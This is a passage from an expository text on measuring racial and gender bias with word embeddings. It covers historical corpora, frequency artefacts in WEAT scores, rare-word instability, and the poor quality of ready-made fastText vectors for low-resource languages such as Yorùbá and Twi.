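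This history of American stereotypes leaves out Black Americans. Garg and colleagues identified ethnic groups by surname, and their procedure produced almost the same list for Black and white Americans, so they dropped the comparison. Their Asian list consisted mainly of Chinese surnames. In 1910, those names presumably appeared in American books mostly because other people were writing about Chinese immigrants. The adjectives from that decade are therefore good evidence of hostility among authors, but not of how Chinese Americans described themselves.

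### A library with one copy of each book

Pechenick and colleagues compare Google Books to a library that holds one copy of each book. Apart from reprints, a bestseller counts the same as a book that nobody bought, so authors gain influence over the data by writing a lot. Between 1940 and 1953, Upton Sinclair published 11 novels about a character called Lanny Budd. In Google's English fiction data, *Lanny* appears more often than *Hitler* for most of the Second World War.

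Scientific and medical texts also make up a growing share of the collection during the twentieth century. In the 1960s the capitalized *Figure*, as used in captions, became more common than *figure*. Even Google's first fiction data set contained a lot of medical writing. An association that grows stronger between 1950 and 1990 may therefore come from the growing number of journals, even if popular attitudes did not change.

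Pechenick and colleagues concluded that these problems cast doubt on the vast majority of existing claims based on the data. They made an exception for the second fiction set, from 2012, which scientific texts had hardly affected. Genre balancing should also have reduced the influence of scientific texts on the vectors that Garg and colleagues used, but it cannot show which books people read.

### Fewer words about Black Americans

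Kocyigit, Andy and Wijaya (2023), in *A Novel Method for Analysing Racial Bias*, avoided the surname problem by searching for individuals. They collected the names of about 22,000 people with American connections from Wikidata and looked for the full names in Google's American English 5-grams (strings of five consecutive words) from 1850 to 2000. Only about 3,000 appeared. Mentions of African Americans increased over the period, but in every decade the average African American figure's name had fewer surrounding words than the average white figure's.

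The data exclude people whom authors seldom mentioned. Google includes only phrases that recur, so a person who appears once, in a sentence that nobody repeated, is missing. Each phrase has at most five words, so a first name and surname leave room for no more than three words of context.

Unequal amounts of text can distort a comparison, because embedding methods tend to place rare words near other rare words. Kocyigit and colleagues therefore replaced each name with a marker for the person's group and drew equal samples for the two groups. For each group in each decade, they sampled 500,000 words from the group's own contexts and four times as many from the other group's. Training moved the group's vector towards the first sample and away from the second. Equal sampling stops the larger group from dominating, but it adds no new evidence about the smaller one. The data for the 1850s contained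 only about 100,000 5-grams, so the program must have drawn many words repeatedly.

The clearest result came from counting words on a list of insults and other hurtful terms. These words were more common around African American figures throughout the period, and still about 50 percent more common in recent decades. The learned vectors are harder to interpret. In the 1860s, the white vector was closer to *superior* and the African American one was closer to *subordinate*. But in the 1940s, the African American vector was closer to *renowned* and *celebrated*, and one of the two largest gaps in the 1870s was between *grainy* and *floury*. Some of these gaps may mean very little, because the training method is designed to push the groups apart.

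### Corpora built from missing writers

Some researchers have instead built corpora from writers whom general collections neglect. The Women Writers Project's *Methodology* describes models trained on texts that women wrote, translated or compiled between 1526 and 1850. The project uses transcriptions instead of raw scans, and its markup lets researchers exclude passages by other people, such as an editor's preface. In the project's tests, models worked best when the team did not run the texts through software that standardises old spelling.

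For comparison, the project trained models on general collections of early books, cut down to roughly the same number of words per century. The collections do not yet match in genre, so a difference between them could come from the share of poetry or drama rather than gender. The project makes published women easier to study, but it cannot recover the words of women who never learned to write.

In *Leveraging the alignment between machine learning and intersectionality*, Nelson (2021) trained a model on first-person narratives from the nineteenth-century American South. In slides for an earlier talk, Nelson (2020) counted 414 texts, though the categories add up to slightly more: 48 by Black women, 41 by white women, 89 by white men, and 243 by Black men or about Black people. She represented Black women by adding the vectors for *woman* and *negro*, a common term at the time, and white women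 by adding the vectors for *woman* and *caucasian*. The similarity to *dainty* was 0.40 for white women, 0.26 for Black women, 0.25 for white men and 0.11 for Black men.

Nelson measured how close each of the four groups was to words for politics, the economy, culture, domestic life and authority. Words about culture, such as *refinement*, mainly separated the groups by race, and domestic words separated them by gender. Black men were closer to the language of authority than white women were, even though white women had real authority over Black men. To estimate the uncertainty, Nelson trained 40 more models on random resamples of the sentences.

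Nelson cautions that the corpus over-represents abolitionist views. That bias strengthens her main finding, because abolitionist writing should have given Black people more cultural standing than most white Southerners did, and the model still associated culture with white people. The result about authority is less secure, because more than half of the texts are by Black men or about Black people, which may have brought Black men closer to the language of authority.

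The model also merges the usage of very different authors. Its single vector for *Negro* combines how formerly enslaved people and white memoirists used the word. A white woman created the supposedly Black narrator of one book from 1857. Nelson partly addressed this problem by closely reading the relevant passages in the original texts.

### Newspapers from slave societies

In *Measuring Intersectional Biases in Historical Documents*, Borenstein, Stańczak and colleagues (2023) studied about 13,000 issues of Caribbean newspapers, nearly all from the 1770s to the 1870s. Their software found 601,468 people but identified only 8,525 as non-white, including 1,548 women. The true numbers must be higher, because the software counted people as white unless the text indicated otherwise. The newspapers seldom named non-white people, and the researchers knew of no list of common non-white names from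 the period, so they could not use names to compare racial groups in a WEAT. They used the names of Caribbean, African and European countries instead, which is a weaker test because people may regard a place differently from its inhabitants.

Because of scanning errors, the researchers had to choose between stable vectors and vectors that suited the period. They trained each type of model five times and measured how much a word's 20 nearest neighbours overlapped between runs. They also tested whether 110 common misspellings ended up close to the correct words. Models that split words into fragments had overlaps of 0.63 to 0.66, where 1 would mean identical neighbours, but placed only 37 to 41 percent of the misspellings near the right word. The whole-word model the researchers chose had a lower overlap, 0.59, but placed 64 percent of the misspellings correctly.

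Modern pretrained vectors would have given a different picture of the period. Manual labour lies closer to men than to women in the Google News vectors, but closer to women in the vectors trained on Caribbean newspapers.

Local training still reflects the views of the people who wrote the newspapers. Most were Europeans, and only wealthy white men could afford to place advertisements, which make up much of the text. When Borenstein and colleagues scored the pleasantness of the adjectives describing each group, non-white women scored highest. The researchers suspect that the high score came from advertisements offering women for sale or hire, in which an agreeable character was a selling point, so it may not reflect respect.

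Park and Cordell (2025), in *A Data-driven Investigation of Euphemistic Language*, studied seven US newspapers from 1850 to 1865. Three were northern and anti-slavery, and four were southern and pro-slavery. They searched for scanning errors such as *slaveto* and removed reprints, then trained word2vec on passages that contained *slave* or *servant*. If they had kept the reprints, an advertisement that ran every day could have dominated the results.

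In both regions, *slave* lay near legal, political and economic words. *Servant*, which southern newspapers also used for enslaved people, lay near words such as *cook*, *linen* and *apron* in the South and near religious words in the North. Park and Cordell conclude that southern editors used *servant* to make slavery sound like ordinary domestic life.

That is a plausible reading of the southern newspapers, but the northern result may have little to do with slavery. *Servant* could also mean a paid domestic worker, and *god*, *christ* and *faithful* often appear with it in religious writing. *Obedient* and *respectfully* were also near *servant* in newspapers from both regions. Park and Cordell connect these words with the behaviour that a white supremacist society expected. But letters that ended "your obedient servant" may explain much of the pattern, and a static embedding cannot separate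 these uses of *servant*.

Libraries have preserved more newspapers with white editors than with Black editors. Chronicling America, the Library of Congress collection that Park and Cordell used, has often excluded Black newspapers. Park and Cordell do not claim to describe the lives of enslaved people.

### From print to public opinion

The match with the census is the best evidence that historical embeddings reflect something beyond the books themselves. But a census records how many women worked as nurses, not whether people thought of nurses as gentle. Garg and colleagues acknowledge this limit and warn that writing from 1910 may not fully reflect popular attitudes at the time. They also checked the embeddings against human ratings of adjectives, but those ratings begin only in 1977. A good match for women also does not show that the embeddings are reliable for groups with much less text.

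Beelen and colleagues object to calling newspapers a "mirror" of society or a "window" on it. They compare digitised collections to Russian dolls, with the researcher's sample several layers away from the society that produced the newspapers. Even a complete set of surviving newspapers would reflect the interests of owners, editors and advertisers. They criticise studies that use such text to estimate the happiness or morality of whole societies.

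Defenders of this research reply that published text is worth studying in its own right. Garg and colleagues say it shows the attitudes that popular culture expressed. *Is language evolution grinding to a halt?* (2015) describes word frequencies in Google Books as a deceptive guide to popularity, but the collection as a useful record of vocabulary. Kocyigit and colleagues add that books can influence what readers regard as normal, so biased descriptions matter even if they misrepresent what most people believed at the time.

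This is a good reason to study print, but it supports only claims about print. Embeddings can be evidence that American authors in 1910 associated Chinese surnames with *barbaric*. Showing that most Americans shared that view would require other evidence, such as letters, diaries or the testimony of people who published nothing. Even showing what Americans read would require sales or library records, because Google Books gives a little-read book the same weight as a popular one.

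## What happens to words that the training text rarely contains?

Filters, archives and publishers seldom remove every mention of a community, but the training program usually has only a few to learn from. It gives no vector to a word that appears less often than a set minimum, and the vector for a word just above that minimum depends heavily on chance. Rarity also shifts vectors in a consistent way, which researchers can easily mistake for prejudice.

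### Too rare for a vector

Developers set a minimum count because two or three uses of a word give little information about it. Mikolov and colleagues required five occurrences. *Matched-null testing of word embedding geometry* (Quigley, 2026) used the same minimum on 500 million tokens of English Wikipedia and capped the vocabulary at 400,000 words. Only 15 percent of the text's roughly 2.6 million distinct word forms got vectors. Many of the others were presumably misspellings and stray numbers, but surnames, place names and dialect words also tend to be rare.

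The cut-off determines which groups a researcher can study. Carlson and colleagues tested several minimum counts for their 2024 vectors and chose 20 because the trained vectors then came closest, on average, to the best possible fit to the co-occurrence counts. Their Wikipedia and Gigaword file has about 1.29 million words, compared with 400,000 in the 2014 version. The additions include *nonbinary*, *latinx*, *transwoman* and *bipoc*, so anyone who used the 2014 file to study attitudes to nonbinary people could not look up the word. These words were probably added partly because the text is newer and partly because the vocabulary is larger.

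Bias tests use fixed word lists, and researchers usually skip any listed word that has no vector. Spliethöver, Keiff and Wachsmuth (2022), in *No Word Embedding Model Is Perfect*, point out that this makes models harder to compare, since two scores with the same label may come from different words. The missing words are often names. If 14 of a group's 16 listed names have vectors in a national newspaper's embedding and only five have vectors in a local paper's, the two scores are based on different sets of names. Readers can't know this unless the researchers report which names they skipped.

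Losing names also makes prejudice harder to detect. In a WEAT, researchers test significance by reshuffling the names between two groups. If a cut-off leaves only three names in each group, there are 20 ways to divide them, so even the most extreme result has a 5 percent chance of arising from a random division. Researchers usually require a chance below 5 percent, so the result could not be significant even if the text were very prejudiced.

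Some rare words get a vector but lose most of it when developers compress the file. In the embeddings that *What Does Each Part of Speech Need?* (2026) examines, words seen fewer than 100 times make up 86 percent of the vocabulary. One compression scheme kept an average of 25 numbers per word and gave more storage to common words. Words seen at least 1,000 times kept nearly all of their 300 numbers. Words seen fewer than 100 times kept none, and the program replaced each of their vectors with the average for the word's group, adjusted for length. On a test of rare nouns, the correlation with the expected similarities fell from about 0.37 to between 0.26 and 0.29.

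### What twenty appearances can establish

If the program looks at ten words on either side, a word that appears 20 times in a corpus has 400 context slots (20 occurrences × 20 neighboring words). A word that appears 20,000 times has 400,000. Suppose both words have the same meaning, and a third word fills one in every 1,000 slots around each of them.

| | Word seen 20 times | Word seen 20,000 times |
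|---|---|---|
| Context slots | 400 | 400,000 |
| Expected appearances of the companion | 0.4 | 400 |
| Chance of missing the companion altogether | 67% | practically zero |
| Typical error in the count | 158% | 5% |

Suppose a companion word has a 1 in 1,000 chance of filling each of the 400 slots around a rare word. The chance that it never appears is 0.999 to the power of 400, or about 0.67. Its expected count is 0.4, but the actual count must be a whole number, so it can never match the true rate. If the companion appears once, it fills one slot in 400, which is two and a half times its true rate. The typical error is roughly the square root of the expected count, which is 0.63 for the rare word and 20 for the common word, where the expected count is 400.

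GloVe's weights reduce the influence of such accidents without correcting them. The weight is 0.03 for a companion seen once, 0.11 for one seen five times and 1 for one seen 100 times. GloVe ignores counts of zero, so it doesn't distinguish a companion that the corpus happened to miss from one that never goes with the word. A very common companion, such as *the*, might fill one slot in 20, so it would appear about 20 times around the rare word and have a weight of 0.30, over nine times that of a companion seen once. The most reliable evidence about a rare word therefore concerns companions that it shares with almost every other word.

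This calculation treats every slot as a separate draw, which makes it too optimistic for real text. Twenty mentions of a surname may all come from one court case, and so add little to a single mention. But a vector also combines evidence from many nearby words. If *garlic*, *simmer* and *sauté* each appear once near an unfamiliar word, together they suggest food. Twenty varied mentions may be enough to place a surname among other surnames, but they are much less likely to show whether it lies slightly nearer to pleasant words than to unpleasant ones, which is what a bias test measures.

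Johannes Hellrich and Udo Hahn reported in 2016 that English words of medium frequency had the least stable nearest neighbours, so rarer words are not always less stable. Still, an ordinary embedding file stores a vector learned from 20 uses in the same format as one learned from 20 million and gives no margin of error for either, although researchers have since developed ways to estimate one.

### How frequency changes similarity

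Frequency has a systematic effect on word vectors, in addition to the random errors that scarcity causes, which tend to cancel out over a long list of names. Valentini, Sosa and colleagues (2022), in *Investigating the Frequency Distortion of Word Embeddings*, isolated this effect by shuffling all the words in English Wikipedia. Each word kept its frequency but lost its usual neighbours, so no pair of words should have been more similar than any other.

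They then trained skip-gram, GloVe and fastText on the shuffled text. In all three, pairs of common words still had high cosine similarities, while most other pairs had lower ones. Similarity depended on word frequency under all 78 combinations of settings they tried. The two directions in which skip-gram's vectors varied most were also closely related to frequency, in both the original and the shuffled Wikipedia text.

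This is probably because common words in shuffled text each appear near a broad sample of the whole vocabulary, so their vectors become alike. A rare word has only a few random neighbours, which differ from those of other rare words. Contextual models such as BERT show a related distortion for the names of rarely mentioned countries.

Valentini and colleagues also made the word *he* rarer without changing how it was used. They deleted random sentences containing *he* until its count fell from about 12 million to 10,000, while *she* stayed above 3 million. They measured each word's gender lean as its similarity to *she* minus its similarity to *he*. The remaining sentences used *he* in the same ways as before, so these leanings should not have changed. With GloVe, however, common words moved towards *she*, now the more common pronoun, and rare words moved towards *he*. *War* and *battle* ended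 up looking more female than *hostess*, and *lioness* looked more male than *wrestler*.

The shift differed among the three methods. In skip-gram it mainly affected common words, whereas in fastText every word eventually leaned female. Making *european* rarer in the training text while keeping the frequency of *african* almost unchanged had similar effects on a measure of ethnic association.

This is a problem for historical studies because how often authors mention a group changes from decade to decade. In the Google Books data that Kocyigit and colleagues used, for example, mentions of African Americans became more common, so associations could change even if authors described people the same way throughout.

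Valentini and colleagues suggest choosing comparison words with similar frequencies, or duplicating random documents until the frequencies match. Duplication can correct the systematic shift, but it adds no information, because a thousand copies of the same 20 passages still contain only 400 different context slots.

### Gender bias in meaningless text

Valentini, Fernandez Slezak and colleagues (2022) showed in *The Undesirable Dependence on Frequency of Gender Bias Metrics* that the problem affects files that people download. They scored words with the WEAT's formula s(w, A, B), where A was eight female words such as *she* and *daughter*, and B was eight male words such as *he* and *son*. In the 2014 GloVe file trained on Wikipedia and Gigaword, roughly the 3,000 most common words leaned male on average, and rarer words leaned female. In the Google News vectors, the 100 most common words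 leaned strongly male.

Those results could have reflected real usage, since common words might appear more often near male words. To test this, the researchers trained new embeddings on five shuffled copies of Wikipedia and averaged the scores. More frequent words still leaned more male in both GloVe and skip-gram, and rare words still leaned female in GloVe.

The probable cause is that the male words appear about three times as often as the female words in Wikipedia (some 25 million times versus 8 million). In an embedding that places common words near one another, common words will lie closer to *he* than to *she* even when the text is meaningless. The imbalance in pronouns is a form of bias, but a researcher can measure it by counting, and it should not affect a score meant to show how a text portrays women and men.

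As an alternative, Valentini and colleagues tested a score based on pointwise mutual information, a measure of how much more often two words appear together than their separate frequencies would predict. For a word x and the same two lists, the score simplifies to

bias(x) = log [ P(x | A) / P(x | B) ]

P(x | A) is the share of context slots around the words in list A that x fills. Suppose *nurse* fills 30 of every 100,000 slots around the female words and 10 of every 100,000 around the male words. The ratio is 3, and its natural logarithm is about 1.1. This result would be the same even if the male words were three times as common as the female words, because each share is relative to its own list.

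This score did not clearly depend on word frequency in either the original or the shuffled text, though it leaned slightly male at every frequency. It is also noisy for rare words, because a single chance appearance near a listed word can change the ratio substantially. If a word never appears near any word from one of the lists, the score cannot be calculated without adding a small constant.

The score has another disadvantage for small groups, because it counts only words that appear near one another. If a newspaper calls islanders *filthy* and the researcher's list contains only *dirty*, the score misses the insult. An embedding could detect it, because *filthy* and *dirty* have similar vectors. Researchers need this ability to generalise most when the text rarely mentions a group, but an embedding may also show prejudice that the text doesn't contain.

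### When rarity looks like dislike

Writers use positive words more often than negative ones, and a word's frequency affects how similar its embedding is to those of other words. As a result, a bias test can indicate hostility toward a group that the text only mentions less often.

Suppose that in some embedding, pairs of common words have a cosine similarity of 0.30 and all other pairs have 0.20. The training text uses white and Black names in the same way, but white names and pleasant words are common, while Black names and unpleasant words are rare. White names then have a similarity of 0.30 with pleasant words and 0.20 with unpleasant ones, while Black names have 0.20 with both. The Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT) would show a bias against Black people even though the text contained none.

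*Understanding Undesirable Word Embedding Associations* (2019) showed that the WEAT can give a non-zero score even when neither set of words is biased. It notes that researchers often miss this problem because gendered words tend to have partners of similar frequency, such as *man* and *woman*. But some gendered pairs differ considerably, with *he* more than three times as common as *she* in Wikipedia, and the gap in frequency between minority and majority names can be far larger.

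van Loon, Giorgi and colleagues (2022), in *Negative Associations in Word Embeddings Predict anti-Black Bias Across Regions*, found what appears to be this effect in real data. They collected 1.12 billion tweets from 214 US metropolitan areas, dating from 2010 to 2014, and removed retweets. Most areas had too few tweets to train a good embedding. The researchers therefore trained a word2vec model on about a million tweets sampled equally from all the areas, then continued training a separate copy on 500,000 tweets from each area. They repeated this five times and averaged the results.

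For each area they ran a WEAT with the names and the pleasant and unpleasant words that Caliskan and colleagues had used, leaving out names that were too rare. A higher score meant a stronger association between Black names and unpleasant words. They compared the scores with five measures of racial attitudes or division:

- implicit bias, from the Implicit Association Test
- explicit bias, from people's ratings of how warmly they felt towards Black and white Americans
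- racial resentment among white survey respondents
- opposition to affirmative action among white survey respondents
- residential segregation

The table gives the strength of each relationship, where zero means none. An asterisk marks statistically significant results. The standard controls were poverty, population, density, education, rural households and region. The last two rows each control for a single factor.

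| Controlling for | Implicit bias | Explicit bias | Racial resentment | Opposition to affirmative action | Residential segregation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.23* | 0.23* | −0.19* | −0.23* | −0.19* |
| Standard controls | 0.22* | 0.14* | −0.10* | −0.18* | −0.12* |
| Black share of population | 0.12* | 0.16* | −0.09 | −0.12 | −0.12 |
| Black share of name mentions | 0.06 | 0.10 | −0.05 | −0.08 | −0.12 |

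The relationship between WEAT scores and implicit bias fell from 0.23 to 0.06 and lost significance when the researchers controlled for how often Black names appeared relative to white ones. None of the other four relationships remained significant either. Without this control, the WEAT had seemed to work well as a measure of implicit bias, and the standard controls hardly changed that result. People tweeted Black names less often where fewer Black Americans lived, and WEAT scores were higher in those places, so a researcher who used only the standard controls could have mistaken a scarcity of Black residents for prejudice.

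The negative numbers were an early sign of a problem, since they meant that the WEAT showed less bias against Black people in areas where white respondents expressed more racial resentment. The signs may differ because the two survey measures include only white respondents, while the averages for implicit and explicit bias also include Black respondents. Black respondents would presumably lower those averages in areas with large Black populations.

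van Loon and colleagues conclude that name frequency explains all five relationships. The evidence is strong for implicit bias and weaker for segregation, where the estimate stayed at −0.12 and only its significance changed. The study also explains differences between areas, not the overall level of bias. It does not show that the national association between Black names and unpleasant words is an illusion. The researchers used one version of word2vec and argued for the link between frequency and positivity without testing it separately. But they were not the first to notice a pattern of this kind. Wolfe and Caliskan had found in 2021 that minority names' scores on such tests were closely related to how often the names appeared.

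### How far the frequency effect reaches

A word's close neighbours in an embedding depend mainly on the words that appear near it in the text, and less on its frequency. Quigley repeated the shuffling experiment in late 2026 and estimated how many independent directions a word's 20 nearest neighbours spread across. For skip-gram trained on normal text, the estimate was about 27, compared with 61 for random points with a similar overall spread, so the words formed organised neighbourhoods. After shuffling, the estimate was 71, compared with 76 for random points, so skip-gram had lost most of that organisation, and GloVe lost all of it.

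On two measures of the broader layout, beyond a word's immediate neighbours, however, the shuffled models reproduced at least 87 percent of the pattern in the originals. GloVe's 300-number vectors effectively varied along only about 11 directions, which Quigley suspects follow a curve from rare words to common ones.

This partly confirms the work of Valentini and colleagues and suggests that a list of nearest neighbours is safer evidence than a WEAT score, which often compares words that lie far apart. But Quigley did not measure bias, and studied only the 100,000 most common words in each embedding, so rarer words could behave worse.

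Ono, Ross and Saiki (2026), in *Calibrating WEAT Against Anisotropy*, tested whether correcting the uneven spread of word vectors changes bias scores. They used whitening, which rescales vectors so that they vary equally in all directions and no single direction dominates the cosine similarity. They ran the ten original WEATs on seven embedding models, before and after whitening. Of the 70 results, 12 lost statistical significance and 10 gained it.

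Eight of the 12 results that lost significance came from tests of race. In GloVe, the effect size for one set of names fell from 0.95 to 0.24. The effects in two other race tests shrank but remained significant. The effect in the main gender test barely changed, from 1.72 to 1.63. All ten newly significant results came from contextual models. In the two static embeddings, GloVe and word2vec, whitening removed four of 20 significant results.

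The rarity of Black names could explain why the race tests were affected most, since the dominant directions in static embeddings are related to word frequency. Ono and colleagues did not test this explanation and leave the cause open. Whitening does not always improve an embedding. On a standard test, it raised GloVe's correlation with human judgments of word similarity from 0.48 to 0.59 but lowered word2vec's from 0.69 to 0.66. The corrected GloVe scores are therefore more trustworthy than the corrected word2vec scores. Ono and colleagues conclude that the bias measurements are less reliable than people thought, and they warn readers not to infer that the models are less biased.

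Other findings hold after controlling for word frequency. *The Male Abstraction Bias in Internet Culture and Large Language Models* (2026) reports that abstract words have more masculine associations than concrete words in most of the 12 language models it tested. The pattern remained after the researchers controlled for word frequency, length, number of meanings and part of speech, and it also held among the least common fifth of the words. Language models differ from static embeddings, but the study shows that careful measurement can work for rare words when there are thousands of them to average over. A researcher studying a small community may have only a dozen surnames to average over.

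Training methods designed for rare words help somewhat. Spliethöver and colleagues collected 500,000 articles from 47 US news outlets and tested whether embeddings reproduced the differences between liberal and conservative social attitudes that psychologists had described. Standard word2vec matched the psychologists' findings poorly. A method that tries to remove information about word frequency from the vectors and two methods based on BERT came closer, but none matched the findings fully. The comparison is indirect because the psychologists studied people's beliefs, not news articles.

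### Whose names are on the list?

Each of these tests depends on a list of words that someone chose. In *Bad Seeds*, Antoniak and Mimno (2021) gathered 178 such lists from 18 widely cited papers on measuring bias. Seven of the papers had reused lists from earlier bias research. Few researchers had checked how common the words were in their own corpus, and in one case Antoniak and Mimno could not find the full list.

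Measurements of bias can depend on which words are chosen to represent a group. Antoniak and Mimno took six published lists of words for women and measured how close each lay to unpleasant words in embeddings of book reviews. The results were similar across lists for reviews of romance novels but varied widely for reviews of history and biography, so a scholar comparing the two genres could reach different conclusions depending on the list. *Understanding Undesirable Word Embedding Associations* shows that someone could choose the comparison words to make a given word look either male or female.

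Any choice of names to represent a group that rarely appears in the training text has a drawback. Distinctive names such as *Lakisha* and *Latoya* identify the group clearly but tend to be rare, while common surnames have stable vectors but may not identify the group. Antoniak and Mimno found one published pair of lists in which *Harris* and *Robinson* appeared as both Black and white names, and the two lists were hardly distinguishable in the embedding.

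The attribute words can also make a group's score misleading. The list of unpleasant words that Caliskan and colleagues borrowed from psychology includes *poverty*, *jail*, *cancer* and *divorce*. If a newspaper campaigned against poverty in a Black neighbourhood, its articles would place residents' names near *poverty*, and the WEAT would count this as an unpleasant association, just as it would count an insult. When a group appears in only a few articles, one such campaign could determine its score.

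### Reading a score for a scarce group

A high bias score for a rarely mentioned group may be a false alarm, even if it is statistically significant. If the names in one set are all rarer than those in the other, that difference in frequency alone may produce a highly significant result. The WEAT's significance test, which reshuffles names between the sets, also treats every vector as exact, including those learned from only 20 mentions.

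A low bias score doesn't rule out real prejudice in the training text. The most informative names may have no vectors, too few names may remain for a significant result, or noise may obscure a real difference. Word frequency can also lower the score, because rare words in GloVe tend to lie near other rare words. If the test uses common unpleasant words, such as *bad*, and unusual pleasant ones, a rare surname may lie closer to the pleasant words even when the text is hostile to the group.

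A score is better evidence when the two groups' names are about equally common. Researchers can often achieve this by choosing rare majority names to match the rare minority ones. Matching removes the systematic advantage of the common names but leaves both sets noisy, so researchers should also check that the result holds for other reasonable lists of names and disappears when the text is shuffled. A score that passes these checks shows that the two sets of names appear in different contexts in the corpus. It does not show whether the reason is contempt, hardship or the subjects that journalists chose to cover.

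People who download an embedding without its training corpus can do few of these checks. They cannot shuffle the corpus, and the released GloVe and Google News files do not give word counts, so Valentini and colleagues had to rely on each word's rank in the file. Someone who has the corpus can count the names, find the 20 passages that mention a family and read them in a few minutes.

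## How well do ready-made embeddings serve languages with little text online?

Reading the passages a vector was trained on only helps someone who knows the language. In 2018 five researchers at Facebook released embeddings for 157 languages, far more than five people could read. Many of these are low-resource languages, which have little digital text to train on even if many people speak them. Yorùbá has over 50 million speakers, mostly in West Africa, yet most of the words in its embedding file seem to come from other languages.

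### One recipe for 157 languages

For *Learning Word Vectors for 157 Languages*, Grave, Bojanowski and colleagues (2018) used the September 2017 edition of Wikipedia and the May 2017 release of Common Crawl, about 24 terabytes of text. Web pages often mix languages, so they used a program to predict the language of each line. The program was trained to recognise 176 languages using text from Wikipedia and Tatoeba, a website of example sentences. The team kept lines of more than 100 characters with a confidence score of at least 0.8, deleted duplicates, which made up 37 percent of the crawl text, and trained fastText on the rest.

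"Learning Word Vectors for 157 Languages" uses text from Common Crawl as well as Wikipedia because most Wikipedias are small. Only 82 had more than 10 million tokens. Hindi's had 40 million, compared with 1.4 billion for German, and Common Crawl added 1.9 billion tokens of Hindi.

Grave and colleagues tested the vectors with analogies. Given *Paris*, *France* and *Berlin*, the program subtracts the vector for *Paris* from the one for *France* and adds the one for *Berlin*. The result should be closest to the vector for *Germany*. They tested ten languages this way, and wrote the French, Hindi and Polish questions themselves. Adding the crawl raised accuracy from 47 to 70 percent in Finnish and from 16 to 32 percent in Hindi, but lowered it slightly in German, French and Spanish. Hindi still scored far below the other nine languages, which ranged from 65 to 78 percent. Differences between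 the languages' questions may explain part of the gap, but Grave and colleagues acknowledged that the Hindi vectors were much worse.

They released vectors for the other 147 languages without a score, and many of those languages had much less text than Hindi.

### Foreign words in the Yorùbá file

Alabi, Amponsah-Kaakyire and colleagues (2019), in *Massive vs. Curated Embeddings for Low-Resourced Languages*, examined Facebook's vectors for Yorùbá and for Twi, which has about 9 million native speakers in Ghana. Twi was not among the 157 languages and appeared only in an earlier release, which covered 294 languages and used only Wikipedia. The Twi file held 935 words. The Twi Wikipedia contained 5,820 tokens when Alabi and colleagues downloaded it.

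The Yorùbá file from the 157-language release contained about 150,000 words, but some 135,000 of them appeared to belong to other languages, mainly English, French and Arabic. This count is rough because the researchers ran a language detector on single words. The detector did not support Yorùbá, so they assumed that any word it could not identify was Yorùbá.

Even a very accurate language detector can fill a Yorùbá file with text in other languages, because Yorùbá is so rare on the web. Suppose a crawl has a billion lines, 10,000 of them in Yorùbá. The detector recognises all 10,000 but also mislabels one in 10,000 of the other lines as Yorùbá. That adds about 100,000 lines to the Yorùbá file, so only one line in eleven is in Yorùbá. The same error rate would hardly affect the German file, because German is far more common on the web.

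The detector was probably poorly trained to recognize Yorùbá. Its training text for the smaller languages came largely from their Wikipedias, and Alabi and colleagues found a good deal of interference from other languages in the two Wikipedias they studied. *GlotCC* (2024) describes another weakness of fastText's detectors, which can confuse an unfamiliar sequence of letters with one from their training text.

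*Quality at a Glance* (Kreutzer, Caswell and colleagues, 2021) showed how common such errors are. For the study, 51 volunteers read samples of up to 100 lines from 205 corpora, each covering one language or language pair, in five large multilingual collections. Fifteen of the corpora had no correct sentences, and 87 were less than half usable. Corpora for African languages were among the worst. Much of the "Hawaiian" in mC4, the multilingual counterpart of C4, was Twi, and much of the "Shona" was Kinyarwanda. A detector that does not cover a language may label its text as a language that looks similar.

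One of the five collections, OSCAR, resembles the fastText training text because both were built by running a fastText detector over Common Crawl line by line. It did best of the five, with 87 percent of lines correct in the average language, but 7 of the 51 languages that the volunteers checked had no correct lines. The fastText vectors may have come from somewhat cleaner text, because OSCAR's makers kept short and doubtful lines. The volunteers also concentrated on the smallest corpora, so these figures exaggerate the problem for the collections as a whole.

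Developers had missed these faults partly because they looked at averages. In mC4, 93 percent of sentences were correct if every sentence counted equally, but only 72 percent if every language did. The eight largest languages supply more than 63 percent of the sentences, and their text is nearly perfect. One result is a long list of supported languages that gives a false impression of progress, which Kreutzer and colleagues call "representation washing". A quick look at the text would often have exposed the faults, since the volunteers needed less than two minutes to reject a sample that contained nothing in the right language.

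Removing the foreign text is harder. A stronger detector raised the share of correct Lingala sentences in one collection from 8 to 80 percent, but it threw out half of the genuine Lingala and cut the corpus from 22,000 sentences to 3,000.

Language detection on web pages is still unreliable. *CommonLID* (Ortiz Suarez, Burchell and colleagues, 2026) tested eight detectors on web text in 109 languages, labelled by volunteers who were mostly native speakers. GlotLID, which covers the most languages, scored 69 out of 100 on this text and 93 on Bible translations, counting only the languages it supports. The two tests cover different sets of languages, but the gap is large. In an example from Common Crawl's post announcing the test, *CommonLID* (2026), a detector labelled an English citation of a Nigerian news article as Dagbani, a language of northern Ghana.

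### What better text changed

Alabi and colleagues then trained their own fastText vectors on text they had collected and checked. To compare these with Facebook's vectors, they had native speakers translate WordSim-353, a list of 353 English word pairs that people had rated for similarity. In Twi they could use only 274 pairs, because the others contained words that translate into longer phrases. The score is a rank correlation, which is 1 if the vectors put the pairs in the same order as the human ratings do and about 0 if the two orders are unrelated.

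| Training text | Yorùbá words | Yorùbá score | Twi words | Twi score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook: Wikipedia | 21,730 | 0.14 | 935 | 0.14 |
| Facebook: Wikipedia and Common Crawl | 151,125 | 0.07 | no file | no file |
| Curated: small and clean | 12,268 | 0.32 | 9,923 | 0.35 |
| Curated: small, with some noisy text | 17,492 | 0.30 | 18,494 | 0.39 |
| Curated: everything collected | 44,560 | 0.39 | 47,134 | 0.39 |

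Vectors trained on the small clean Yorùbá corpus, which had about 1.6 million tokens, scored more than twice as high as Facebook's Wikipedia vectors. Their vocabulary was little more than half the size, so a larger vocabulary cannot explain the gain. It may explain much of the gain in Twi, where the ready-made file has 935 words and must lack most of the words in the test. The best scores in both languages are still well below those of Facebook's English vectors, which reached 0.67 with Wikipedia and 0.78 with the crawl added.

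The smaller differences in the table are less reliable, because with so few word pairs a gap of a few hundredths can easily arise by chance. Even the apparent damage from adding Common Crawl to Yorùbá (0.14 to 0.07) is uncertain, and Facebook also changed its training method between the two releases. Alabi and colleagues credit the gain in the second Twi row to Wikipedia, which they say doubled the vocabulary, but they added only about 7,000 tokens, which cannot contain 8,500 new words. Some setting, such as the minimum count, probably changed as well.

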